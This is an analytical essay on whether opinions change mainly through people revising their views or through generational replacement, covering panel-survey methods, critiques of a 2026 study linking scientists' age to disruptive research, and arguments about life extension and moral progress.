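In 2016, the sociologists Stephen Vaisey and Omar Lizardo compared two theories of cultural change. In one, people keep responding to events, so all cohorts should change together. In the other, people acquire dispositions early and keep them, so most change should appear as differences between cohorts. According to the abstract reprinted in New Savanna's *Is cultural change driven by your peers or, in effect, your death* (2018), Vaisey and Lizardo measured "cultural durability", the share of variation over time that comes from cohorts rather than events. ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, reports that they applied this measure to 164 General Social Survey topics from 1972 to 2014 and found that cohort effects dominated for most of them.

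This comparison favors cohorts because birth years vary far more than survey years. The method also doesn't follow individuals, although both theories are about them.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, therefore turned the theories into two equations for one person's answer y at interview t:

- Active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ
- Settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

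The term v stands for anything that affects the answer at the time, such as a news story, a conversation or a misunderstanding. Under active updating, people start from their previous answer and add v to it, so v carries over into every later answer. Under settled dispositions, each person has a fixed baseline U, and the effect of v disappears by the next interview. In slides for a later talk, *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, Vaisey (2023) paired settled dispositions with demographic replacement and referred to Planck's remark.

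A settled disposition need not be a firm opinion. People who more or less guess each time also fit the second equation if their guesses vary around the same baseline. U includes everything that happened to a person before the first interview, not only in childhood. A woman first interviewed at sixty who changed her mind at fifty-five looks as settled as one who has held the same view since school.

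### The three-interview test

Suppose a respondent, Ruth, rates her support for a policy at 2 out of 7 in 2008 and at 6 in 2010. If she is actively updating, the best prediction for 2012 is 6, because her 2010 answer already reflects everything that has changed her mind and the 2008 answer adds no information. If she has a settled disposition, the two answers are equally good evidence of her baseline, and the best prediction is their average, 4.

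Kiley and Vaisey's formula for the third answer covers both possibilities:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

The weight φ is 1 if only the more recent answer matters and 0.5 if both matter equally. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and would be zero if everyone answered at random. α is a constant. With β at 0.7 and α at 1.2, the prediction for Ruth is 5.4 if φ is 1, 4 if φ is 0.5, and about 4.3 if φ is 0.6.

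Researchers can't tell from Ruth's answers alone which value of φ is right, so they estimate it from everyone who answered three times. The estimate rises above 0.5 when people who gave a new answer at the second interview tend to repeat it at the third. For each question, Kiley and Vaisey compared a version of the formula with φ fixed at 0.5 to one that let φ vary, using a standard criterion that penalises the extra flexibility. They counted a question as showing active updating only if the flexible version did better.

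### Most answers returned to a baseline

Of the 183 questions and scales tested, 75 showed no sign of updating, including many on abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. The other 108 showed some, but most values of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

The question of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape had a φ of 0.62, in the highest quarter of questions. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of those repeated the new answer at the third. If all the changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have repeated the new answer by chance. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, showed evidence of a lasting change.

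That figure is probably about half what it should be. Everyone who changed for good would have repeated the new answer, but the 129 was calculated as if only half of them did. If x people changed for good and half of the others repeated the new answer by chance, then x + (257 − x) ÷ 2 = 147, so x is 37, or 1.6 per cent of the sample. This is still small for a two-year period. Kiley and Vaisey put lasting change below 1 per cent for most questions and below 5 per cent for all of them, and correcting those estimates would also roughly double them if they rest on the same assumption.

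Some of the strongest updating came from questions whose subject had changed. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of all. It was 0.95 in the panel that ran from 2008 to 2012, in which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in the panel that began in 2010, when Obama was president throughout. Respondents in the earlier panel were judging a different president after the first interview, so a changed answer need not mean they had revised a view.

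Other lasting changes had something outside the person's head to sustain them. People who start going to church or to a bar make friends there who expect to see them again, and a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. Americans also made more lasting changes in their party than in how liberal or conservative they considered themselves.

Age mattered less than Planck's remark would suggest. Of the 108 questions with some updating, 86 showed no consistent difference by age. Younger people updated more on 14 questions. For example, people's descriptions of themselves as liberal or conservative no longer showed any sign of updating after age 30. Older people updated more on the other eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which few people have to think about at 22.

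Gay rights were the clearest exception to the general stability. All six questions showed updating, and the ones about same-sex marriage and civil liberties for gay people had the highest values in their categories. Kiley and Vaisey had predicted this because leading Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage during those years and some leading Republicans followed. They argue that the public can pay close attention to only a few issues at a time, so only a few attitudes can change this quickly in any period.

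### A second test, and what both can miss

If someone gives the same answer twice and a different one the third time, the formula can't use the first two answers to estimate φ. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) uses a different statistical method that draws on all three answers. Each answer is equally likely to be the odd one out if answers vary around a fixed baseline, but if views drift, the middle answer tends to lie between the others, so the odd one out is more likely to be the first or last.

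The researchers tested the same questions separately in each panel, which gave 536 cases. A settled model fitted best in 71 per cent of them and an updating model in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted best in all three panels for only three questions: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. The gun question is a useful check on the method, since gun ownership is known to last from one interview to the next. But for 58 questions, the settled model fitted best in one panel and the updating model in another, so the result for a single question can depend on which four years the researchers observed.

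Measurement error also makes people look more settled than they are. If a respondent mishears a question or an interviewer ticks the wrong box, the error is usually gone by the next interview, exactly like a passing mood. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that this pulls φ towards 0.5. How strong the pull is depends on three quantities: the variance S of people's true views, the variance v of permanent shifts between interviews, and the variance m of the errors. If everyone's true view shifts a little at random between interviews and never returns to a baseline,

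φ = (Sm + vS + vm) ÷ (2Sm + vS + vm)

Without errors, φ is 1. When S is 1, v is 0.05 and m is 0.5, φ is about 0.53, and a test on 2,000 people would usually classify the question as settled, even though every real change in this invented population is permanent. After forty years, or twenty intervals, the accumulated shifts would have a variance of 1, as large as the variance in people's starting views. A four-year panel can therefore show that lasting change is small over four years, but not that it is small over a lifetime.

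Two further problems could bias the results in either direction. Repeated interviews may make people think harder about a subject, or tempt them to repeat their earlier answers. Some people also drop out of panels. The researchers weight the remaining answers to compensate, but if the people most likely to change their views are also the most likely to leave, the weights won't fully correct the bias.

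### Longer panels find more change, but not much more

The sociologist Philipp Lersch (2023) used panels that lasted between 3 and 36 years in five countries. He fitted a separate straight line to each person's views over time, so one respondent's view could rise slowly while another's fell or stayed level. This suits slow change better than the updating model, because an experience can affect views long after it happens. A childhood event, for example, may influence someone's views on family life only when they have children.

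Of 428 questions, Lersch's model fitted 297 best and the settled dispositions model fitted 112 best, while active updating fitted none best. Although his results seem to contradict the earlier ones, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the changes he found were small. On average, people moved by about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. This average could still include a minority who moved a long way.

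Edelmann and colleagues think the dispute arose because both sides asked whether people change and not how much. They analysed 609 questions from seven panel surveys in Australia, Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States, and divided the variation in answers into stable differences between people, D, lasting change within people, C, and everything else, which includes errors and passing moods. Their measure, ω, is the share of the systematic variation that comes from change:

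ω = C ÷ (C + D)

If stable differences make up 60 per cent of the variation, lasting change 6 per cent and the rest 34 per cent, ω is 6 ÷ (60 + 6), or about 9 per cent. The median ω was 9.4 per cent and the highest was 26 per cent. Questions about life satisfaction, personal finances or particular political leaders showed the most change, and questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties showed very little.

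For most questions, ω grew as the researchers followed people for longer, as one would expect if small changes accumulate. But the method misses some change because it assumes that each person moves steadily in one direction. If someone becomes more conservative for ten years and then returns to their earlier view, the method treats those changes mostly as noise.

In the GSS panels, change accounted for a smaller share of the variation among university graduates than among non-graduates on more than 80 per cent of the questions. When people described themselves as liberal or conservative, that share was almost four times as large among non-graduates. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that university may fix people's views rather than open them to new information, although graduates also differ from non-graduates in age and social class.

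### Novelists as a natural panel

Many novelists publish for decades, so their books leave a record similar to a panel. In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999 to see whether an author's birth year or a book's publication year better explained changes in the writing. Birth year was the better explanation for 54.7 per cent of the variation that time accounted for.

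Despite the title, this is only a narrow majority, and it leaves a large role for changes that affected writers of all ages. Writers also changed how they wrote during their careers, but much more slowly as they aged, which is more informative for the settled-disposition model. Literary historians usually explain new styles by recent events and innovations. If these results are right, historians should look more at what writers experienced when young, which leaves few traces in the historical record. But a novelist may keep writing the same way either because their tastes are fixed or because readers and publishers want more of the same.

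### How averages can move when most people look settled

Many attitudes were not changing at all, which helps reconcile these findings with the rise in support for same-sex marriage, most of which came from people changing their minds. Vaisey and Kiley also tested a model in which each person has a fixed view and the national average stays the same, and it fitted 83 per cent of the cases acceptably. On questions like these, there is little change for either replacement or conversion to explain, so we can learn little about the causes of large shifts by counting settled questions.

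The tests are also poor at detecting a shift that everyone shares. If all respondents become one point more favourable to a policy between the second and third interviews, the order of their answers stays the same, the constant α absorbs the shift, and φ does not change. One of the two settled models in the 2021 test also allows the average to change between interviews, so a question on which everyone had changed their view by the same amount could count as settled.

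Repeated interviews may have missed lasting changes in adults' views on marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on legalisation and concluded that replacement had driven the change in opinion. But support in the GSS rose by 29 points between 2006 and 2018, and if adult lives last 60 years, replacement could have added at most 20. Many adults must have changed their minds, as Hout concluded from the same surveys. Because this is a yes-or-no question, people who switched answers should have had some effect on φ, Kiley and Vaisey's measure of updating, but temporary changes and errors could have obscured it.

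ω can also be low when conversion is rapid. Suppose people rate a group on a scale from 0 to 100, their usual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and everyone's rating rises steadily by 10 points over ten years. The variance between people is 625, while the variance of each person's ratings around their own midpoint is 10² ÷ 12, or about 8. That makes ω about 1.3 per cent, even though conversion produced the whole rise. For replacement alone to raise the average as much, new adults would have to rate the group 60 points higher than the people who died.

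Edelmann and colleagues infer from their low values that replacement is the more likely source of many changes in a population's views. The invented ratings show that this doesn't follow. Edelmann and colleagues do accept that a shift of two percentage points in support for gay marriage can have huge consequences.

Evidence on implicit attitudes, the automatic associations that people may not report or even notice, also suggests that whole populations can shift. Researchers measure these attitudes by timing how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, "gay" shares a key with "good" and then with "bad". Many psychologists expected such associations to be hard to change. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2022) analyses more than 7 million tests that Americans took on a public website between 2007 and 2020. Implicit bias about sexuality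 fell by 65 per cent, and implicit bias about race and skin tone each fell by about a quarter. Implicit bias about age, disability and body weight changed little or not at all, although people reported less bias on all six subjects when asked directly.

The trends were broadly similar across demographic groups, including age groups, as one would expect if the influences reached nearly everyone. But the data came from new volunteers, not the same people tested repeatedly, so a change in who visited the website could look like a change in attitudes. It is also unclear why bias about sexuality fell so much and bias about body weight did not. One possible reason, based on Kiley and Vaisey's argument about public attention, is that gay rights were constantly debated nationwide in those years and body weight was not.

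## Ageing scientists and the dispute over measuring new ideas

A scientist's papers and reference lists can span forty years, so researchers can use them to study how well people keep up with new ideas as they age. The question matters more now than it did in the 1960s because American professors are much older on average. The largest study of this kind, published in *Science* in May 2026, concluded that older scientists produce less work that replaces established ideas and suggested that universities rethink when professors retire. Within weeks, two critics argued that the study had measured only citing habits.

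### Why professors got older

The average American chemistry professor was 39 in 1960 and 53 in 2010. Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023), in *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?*, calculated these averages from directories that the American Chemical Society published for prospective graduate students. Other fields aged too. The median age of recipients of the standard research grant from the National Institutes of Health rose from 40 in 1980 to 50 in 2010, while the median age of American workers rose from 35 to a little over 40.

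Part of the reason is that new scientists have more to learn. In *Age and Great Invention*, the economist Benjamin Jones found that innovators began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its start, and he attributes this to longer education. New chemistry professors were on average 32 in 1965 and 36 in 2005. Later entry makes a faculty older but doesn't slow turnover, because someone who starts at 36 holds the post for four years less than someone who starts at 32 if both leave at 70.

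Fons-Rosen and colleagues simulated the ageing of the chemistry faculty, changing one factor at a time and holding the others at their 1960s values. Later entry accounted for 26 per cent of the ageing and slower hiring for about half. In the 1960s, when federal research money was plentiful and the baby boomers were going to university, departments hired three professors for every one who left. The ratio fell to 1.4 in the 1970s and below one in the 1980s, while the large group hired in the 1960s grew older.

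Congress ended compulsory retirement in stages. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protected workers between 40 and 65, and an amendment of 1978 raised the upper limit to 70, as Epstein and MacLane recount in *Keep Mandatory Retirement for Tenured Faculty*, which argues for keeping the rule in universities. A law of 1986 removed the limit but let universities go on retiring professors at 70 until 1994. (The University of Chicago's account of the *Science* study and the two critics both credit a Supreme Court ruling, which is wrong.)

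Ending mandatory retirement had a large effect on a small group of professors. Ashenfelter and Card found in *Did the elimination of mandatory retirement affect faculty retirement?* that the retirement rates of professors aged 70 and 71 fell by two-thirds. But both before and after the change, only half of the professors working at 65 were still working at 69, and the rest had left before the old rule could apply to them. A report for the National Science Foundation, which Inside Higher Ed summarised, found minimal effects. The retirement rate among people aged 71 to 75 with doctorates in science, engineering or health fell by only about four percentage points from 87.5 per cent. The two findings are compatible if the second rate counts everyone in the age group, since most of that group had retired before the rule could affect them.

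Estimates of how much of the ageing of science is due to later retirement range from 6 per cent to more than half. The 6 per cent comes from a simulation of chemistry in which only retirement changes. The combination of later retirement and the 1960s hiring boom explains another 20 per cent, because the unusually large group hired then reached retirement age just as mandatory retirement ended. Blau and Weinberg, quoted by Nintil, put the figure at 8 per cent for American scientists in all kinds of employment. *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) gives the highest estimate, for professors from 1995 to 2010, a period that starts just after mandatory retirement ended.

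Blau and Weinberg treated hiring as independent of retirement, whereas Ghaffarzadegan and Xu assumed that universities have a limited number of posts and mostly hire when someone leaves. If a department has a fixed number of posts and professors stay for 36 years instead of 30, it hires a sixth fewer people each year. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu estimate that later retirement cut hiring by about 20 per cent. Their assumption seems more realistic for universities, but less so for science as a whole, since companies can expand when they have work to do.

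### Do older scientists keep up?

In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, the economists Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya measured the uptake of new ideas using the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946, rather than citations. A computer program found the most common phrases of one to three words in titles and abstracts and dated each by its first appearance (*Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas*, Physics Today, 2015). An article that used a recently coined phrase counted as trying out a new idea. Younger researchers tried out new ideas more often, and the teams most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author.

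This is good evidence that younger biomedical researchers take up new ideas sooner, but not that they are better at choosing them, because some new phrases name fashions rather than lasting discoveries. The historical tests of whether age affects the acceptance of theories had a similar weakness, because nearly all of them concerned theories that succeeded.

A study in the *Journal of Human Resources* looked at influence instead. It found that the impact of biomedical scientists' work fell by one-half to two-thirds over their careers, according to Irving's *Younger Scientists Are More Innovative, Study Finds*. Simple comparisons of old and young scientists tend to understate such declines, because the most able scientists have longer careers and so make up a larger share of the older group.

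Ageing has a milder effect on what scientists cite. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports that from the age of 41, professors cite older literature as they age, and a smaller share of their references is recent. Milojević (2012), in *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior*, confirmed that senior authors cite older work but found no general tendency for them to re-cite the same papers much more often. She also found that references in any field get older when the field enters a stable period and builds on its foundations, regardless of who is writing.

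Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, followed 1.1 million scholars who had published for at least twenty years. The papers they cited were on average eight years old at the start of their careers and twelve years old after forty years. The average was highest in mathematics, at about thirteen years, and lowest in computer science, at about seven. The age of cited papers rose faster for scholars whose most cited paper came early. It rose more slowly for those who moved to another institution, changed topics or worked with younger colleagues, although people who seek out change may have been more curious to begin with.

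An increase of one month a year is small. The average age of a scientist's references would rise by twelve months a year if they always cited the same papers, so most scientists renew their references almost as fast as they go out of date. Part of the increase may not be due to ageing. Reference lists now contain older papers than they used to, so a scientist who began in 1970 would probably cite older work in 2010 even if ageing had no effect. Opinion surveys have the same difficulty separating the effects of age and historical period. Cui and colleagues found the increase in every period they examined, and it remained when they allowed for the average age of references in each field, so the general trend is unlikely to explain all of the increase.

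They also claimed that ageing scientists "actively defend" against new ideas. They used software to sort 236 million citations by purpose, and found that scientists were more likely to criticise the work of younger colleagues than that of older ones, and criticised more as their careers went on. But they counted every citation that compared or contrasted results as criticism, even though such citations often just report a difference, as when a chemist notes that her measurement differs from someone else's.

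### Novelty rises and disruption falls

Cui and Evans also published *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* (2026) in *Science* with Yiling Lin and Lingfei Wu. They studied 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020 and had at least three publications. They measured age as academic age, the number of years since a scientist's first publication.

*New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study that separated two kinds of creativity earlier research had often mixed together. A paper is novel if it draws on fields that had not previously been connected, and disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on. Novelty rose with academic age, while disruption fell. The average age of cited papers again rose by about a month per year. The paper a scientist cited most over their career had typically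 appeared about two years before their own first paper, according to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site.

The study therefore suggests that older scientists are creative in a different way, a point Wu makes in interviews. Evans is harsher, telling Steimer that older scientists "are largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them." That is hard to reconcile with reference lists that age by one month a year. The article's example is Einstein, who it says went "from disruptor to gatekeeper" when quantum mechanics threatened his view of the universe, a passage quoted in Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026). But Einstein's resistance produced new physics. The 2022 preprint concedes that experimenters later observed some of the paradoxes he devised as objections to quantum mechanics.

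The finding about disruption rests partly on 64,385 scientists whose careers lasted forty years or more. Their chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive tenth fell sharply with academic age in every field. Following the same people avoids bias from weaker scientists leaving early, but they are only half a per cent of the full sample, and choosing them may itself make disruption appear to decline. A striking early paper helps a scientist get a permanent post, so those who last forty years will tend to have started unusually well, and their later work would look ordinary by comparison even if their ability never changed.

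### How the disruption index works

This is the index that Azoulay and colleagues used in their study of scientists' deaths. To calculate it, take any paper and sort the later papers into groups:

- nᵢ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

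The score, as *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (2023) sets it out in words, is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) ÷ (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

The disruption index runs from −1 to 1. It is based on the idea that a paper that overturns earlier work makes that work unnecessary to cite, while a paper that develops earlier work gets cited along with it.

Suppose three later papers cite a study of coral. Two cite none of the older research the study used, one cites some of it, and no other papers cite that research. The score is (2 − 1) ÷ (2 + 1 + 0), or 0.33. If another 97 papers cite the older research but not the coral study, the score falls to 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01.

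Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, use the same three papers to show how little it takes to get a positive score. Three citations don't make a study a scientific revolution, yet the supplement to the *Science* article claims that the index makes Kuhn's idea of a paradigm shift measurable. Their example leaves out nₖ, which in practice is usually large and pulls most scores towards zero. But a large nₖ doesn't solve the problem when a study counts any score above zero as disruptive, because 0.01 then counts the same as 0.33.

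The *Science* article counts papers this way when it compares countries. It concludes that countries with young scientific workforces, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work than countries with older ones, such as the United States and Britain. Larrègue and Gingras redrew the graph from the published data and labelled the countries at the top. Iraq ranked first, with positive scores for 57.5 per cent of its papers, followed by Nigeria with 56 per cent. India came 26th with 34.3 per cent and China 66th with 26.9 per cent. Scientists in Iraq, Nigeria and China had almost the same average academic age, between 5.2 and 5.5 years, so age can't explain why China's share was less than half of Iraq's.

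Larrègue and Gingras suggest that high scores may reflect the referencing practices of small or poorly funded research systems, or authors citing local work instead of internationally known papers. Gaps in the data could also raise scores. The *Science* study used OpenAlex, a free index of research papers that leaves out references to anything it doesn't contain. If a Nigerian paper cites mostly local reports that OpenAlex lacks, nⱼ and nₖ will both be close to zero, and a single later citation could give the paper the maximum score of 1.

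The same missing references could distort the results on ageing. A scientist with a forty-year career by 2020 must have started by 1980, so their early papers come from a period when, according to Larrègue and Gingras, the gaps are a greater problem. Reference lists have also grown longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite both a study and something it built on. Both problems would make early work look more disruptive than late work. Ranking each paper against others published in the same year would remove much of this bias.

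Larrègue and Gingras go further and argue that the data show only that younger researchers have different referencing practices from their seniors. This is too dismissive, since the score depends mainly on how other people cite a paper, which its author can't control. If later researchers cite papers by younger scientists without also citing earlier work, they must be using those papers differently from papers by older scientists. The index can't show whether the papers replaced the earlier work or were just convenient to cite.

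### The United States and Britain after 1994

The *Science* article tested whether keeping older professors slows renewal by comparing the age of the papers that American and British scientists cited before and after the United States ended compulsory retirement. Its supplement concludes that the change "caused a sustained shift toward citing older literature among U.S. scientists."

The evidence for this is thin. The graph ends in 1999 and shows a statistically significant difference only in 1998 and 1999, when American references were about 0.3 years older than expected from the comparison with Britain. An effect of three or four months within five years is also too large for the additional old professors to have produced through their own papers. In Ghaffarzadegan and Xu's data, the average age of American science and engineering professors rose by 2.5 years between 1995 and 2010, from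 all causes. If a scientist's references get a month older with each year of their career, that rise would add about two and a half months over fifteen years.

Older professors might have a larger effect through their colleagues. The *Science* paper compared preprints with their published versions and found that older reviewers push authors towards older references. It also found that senior members of a research group influence what the others cite. These are plausible ways for a few people to affect many papers, but they would need to more than triple the direct effect within five years.

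Larrègue and Gingras extended the comparison to a longer period. References had been getting older in both countries for decades before 1994, and the two series had a correlation of 0.97 between 1974 and 2010. These are weak objections, because comparing two countries is meant to remove a trend they share, and two rising series can have a correlation near 1 even when one rises slightly faster. Their other findings are stronger objections. In OpenAlex, the gap between the countries begins to open around 1989, five years too early. In the Web of Science, a commercial index with more complete references, there is almost no gap, and the average age of cited papers from 1995 to 2024 was 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain.

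The early gap may have an explanation that supports the *Science* paper. Several states ended compulsory retirement for professors before the federal deadline, mostly between 1988 and 1991, so some effect before 1994 is possible. These states included Wisconsin and, for public universities, New York, Texas and Florida. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu used these differences between states to study the age of professors. Applying the same method to reference lists would be a better test than comparing two countries that differ in many other ways.

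### Results with other measures

*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025), which shares an author with the *Science* article, describes a problem with the disruption index. A citation can look disruptive because the cited work has overturned earlier work, or only because the citing researchers needed a tool. Biologists who cite statistical software, for example, rarely cite the mathematics behind it, but the software hasn't overturned that mathematics.

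Fang and Evans therefore sorted citations to a study by what else the citing paper cites. If it cites more papers that build on the study than papers the study built on, the study serves as a foundation. If it cites neither, the study serves as a self-contained component, which they call generalization. About 74 per cent of the citations that the disruption index treats as disruptive were generalizations. Review articles, which summarise existing knowledge, also score highly on generalization. The foundation measure identified Nobel Prize-winning papers better than the disruption index did.

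A fall in disruption with academic age could therefore mean that older scientists write fewer papers that open new lines of research, or only that they produce fewer tools for other people to use. The new measures could help separate these possibilities, but they also infer a paper's value from its pattern of citations, which is Larrègue and Gingras's main objection. Packalen and Bhattacharya's text analysis avoids that objection and supports the general idea that younger scientists are closer to what is new, but it measures who takes up new ideas, not whose ideas replace the old ones. Larrègue and Gingras also cite research that found no correlation between disruption scores and scientists' own assessments of their work.

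### What a retirement rule could do

Compulsory retirement would make the professoriate somewhat younger. In 2010, 3 per cent of American science and engineering professors were 70 or older. If universities had replaced them with 39-year-olds, the average age of professors on the tenure track but not yet tenured, the average age of all professors would have fallen by about a year. At a rate of one month for each year of professors' age, the papers they cited would then have been about a month more recent. The effect on disruption is unclear, given the problems with the index.

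Larrègue and Gingras point out that France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, yet score no higher on disruption than the United States. This counts against the *Science* paper's argument by its own measure. But if the disruption index can't be used to compare countries, as Larrègue and Gingras argue, then this comparison can't show that mandatory retirement doesn't help.

A stronger argument for a mandatory retirement rule is that it opens posts. Chemists' output stays roughly level between 40 and 60 and then falls markedly, and Fons-Rosen and colleagues found that each generation of chemists published more than the previous one at the same age. A department that replaced a 70-year-old with a new professor would therefore probably publish more papers on average. But it would sometimes lose a very productive scientist. John Goodenough, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry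 at 97, published ten articles in respected journals between 2019 and 2023. The gain also depends on the university filling the post rather than saving the salary.

Universities can also hire more young professors without making anyone leave, which would address the largest cause of ageing in Fons-Rosen's simulation. This would cost more, and universities would have to keep it up, because one burst of hiring would create another large group that ages together, as the 1960s boom did. But it would preserve the kind of team that Packalen and Bhattacharya found most likely to try new ideas, in which a young researcher does the work and an experienced one is in charge.

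## Would longer lives slow moral change?

Professors who are made to retire keep their opinions and their votes. Some philosophers and political thinkers have argued that society benefits because death removes those opinions and votes, and that doctors should therefore not try to extend life far beyond its present limits. Nobody can yet slow ageing in humans, though researchers have done it in yeast, fruit flies and mice.

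### The argument from mortality to renewal

The philosopher Hans Jonas raised the question in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), when some biologists hoped to delay ageing. He pointed out that a population whose members live longer must have fewer births, so its share of young people falls. He borrowed Hannah Arendt's word "natality" for the fact that people keep being born into a world where others have long been living. He thought no amount of experience could replace seeing that world for the first time, as newcomers do. He wrote that this constant new beginning "may well be mankind's hope, its safeguard against lapsing into boredom and routine." He added that he was not making a prediction or even a judgement.

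In a 1991 lecture in Amsterdam, Jonas concluded that the common good forbids us to push life past its natural limit. He argued that anyone who believes in progress should see mortality as a blessing. He still thought that civilisation had a duty to fight premature death everywhere, including death from hunger, disease and war. The lecture was published in 1992 as "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality" and later in Portuguese as Jonas (2009), *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade*.

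Presenting *Our Posthuman Future*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002) called longer lives "individually rational and desirable but socially disastrous." He said people form a view of the world by twenty-five or thirty and keep it, so political change often has to wait for a generation to pass. He also said that many institutions have hierarchies in which status rises with age, and that these would stop working if great-great-grandfathers competed for jobs with their great-great-grandchildren.

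Fukuyama was a member of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. In its report *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the Council imagined people staying in their prime for many decades with no obvious reason to make way for anyone. It feared that "a glut of the able" would block the young and slow innovation.

Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Older adults rarely revise their moral and political views.
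2. The people who replace them hold better views.
3. Nothing else changes a society's views and leaders fast enough.
4. The gain is worth more than the years of life that people lose by dying when they now do.

None of these writers sets it out in quite this way. Jonas cared more about freshness than correctness, and his case doesn't require the young to be right. But anyone who opposes longer lives for the sake of moral progress needs all four.

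The argument that longer lives would slow moral change also depends on longer lives slowing generational turnover. That is close to certain, and the slowdown could be sharpest at the start. If everyone gained 60 years at once, hardly anyone would die of old age for the next 60 years, and a country that wanted to keep its population constant would have to stop having children almost entirely. The Conversation's *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research* argues that the lower birth rates needed to avoid overpopulation would drastically slow turnover and could impede moral progress. The philosopher John K. Davis, who defends life extension in *New Methuselahs* (2018), would offer the treatment only to people who agree to limit their number of children, according to a reader's summary of the book published by Live Forever Club. That condition would address overpopulation by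 slowing turnover further.

### Would healthier old people change their minds more?

Most adult views seem to be settled, at least over the few years for which researchers usually interview the same people. In *If We Solve Aging*, the economist David Friedman questions whether this would still hold if doctors cured ageing. He observes that the usual worries about such a cure assume it would work on the body but not the mind, and that whether this assumption is reasonable depends on why old people think differently.

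A treatment for ageing might reduce stubbornness if it comes from a failing brain, but a rejuvenated person would keep it if, as Mannheim thought, it comes from already having a picture of the world. In the repeated interviews, younger adults revised their views on most questions about as rarely as older ones, which supports Mannheim's explanation. This weakens the idea that people become stubborn late in life, but it makes the first premise easier to defend. A society of healthy 120-year-olds might still hold many opinions that its members had formed a century earlier.

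People with more time ahead of them might also have more reason to learn. A contributor to *How would society change if we cured aging*, a discussion on the Progress Forum website, argues that a scientist with a hundred years to go would see that defending an old paradigm would eventually fail, and would have time to retrain. This is Diamond's argument about ageing economic historians in reverse. The argument applies better to skills than to morals, because changing one's mind about divorce doesn't take years of training, so a longer career adds little to the reward for doing it.

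Davis accepts that most people form their worldview by their mid-forties and change it little afterwards. Agar, in a review of *New Methuselahs*, quotes him as still expecting a "wiser, more mature, less superficial, less violent" society. These views are compatible because people can learn a great deal within a fixed outlook. But if adults lived from 20 to 140 instead of from 20 to 80, about 79 per cent of them would be over 45, up from 58 per cent. Agar advises caution about such forecasts, recalling how plausible it seemed after communism collapsed in Europe that liberal democracy would spread everywhere.

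Fukuyama is the writer most associated with that earlier optimism, and his evidence on generations has also held up poorly. In 2002 he said that only Russians over 65 voted Communist and that the party would disappear once they had died. In the 2021 parliamentary election, when the youngest of those voters would have been 84, the party came second with about 19 per cent. Russian elections are not free, and some people voted Communist because it was the most likely way to hurt the ruling party. But the party had still found new supporters, which a theory of fixed generational loyalties does not predict.

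### Are the newcomers' views better?

If old people never changed their minds, longer lives would slow moral change. This would be a loss only if the change was for the better, and generational replacement does not in itself select for good views.

Younger Americans have been more favourable than their elders to racial equality and to equal roles for men and women. These changes look like progress, but we judge them by standards they helped to give us. Any steady drift in opinion seems like an improvement to the people at the end of it. If each generation since 1950 had been more favourable to segregation than the last, most Americans today would presumably call that progress and regard their grandparents as backward.

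We can partly escape this circle by looking at factual mistakes. Edward Clarke, a Boston doctor, argued in 1873 that intensive study damaged young women's health, and many opponents of women's education relied on such claims. People who disagree about the proper role of women can still find out whether students fall ill. When a moral view loses support after people discover that it depends on a false belief, the change is an improvement by a standard that the older generation shared.

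In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), which deals mainly with Britain's abolition of slavery, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that having power biases people's moral judgement in their own favour. A change is therefore more likely to be an improvement if the powerful had to answer the people they dominated. By this test, a generation that learns contempt for a minority from state broadcasts has not progressed, however sincerely it holds the new view. The test assumes that hearing from the people affected improves moral judgement, which is a much weaker assumption than that today's opinions are correct.

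Conversions offer a further check on whether a new view has better reasons behind it than the old one. People who grew up with the old view know firsthand why it appeals. If many of them hear the case for the new view and adopt it, and few go back, that is some evidence in the new view's favor. The evidence is far from conclusive, because people also convert to fit in. The long rise in support for same-sex marriage does fairly well on this check, although the recent decline in support among Republicans counts against it a little.

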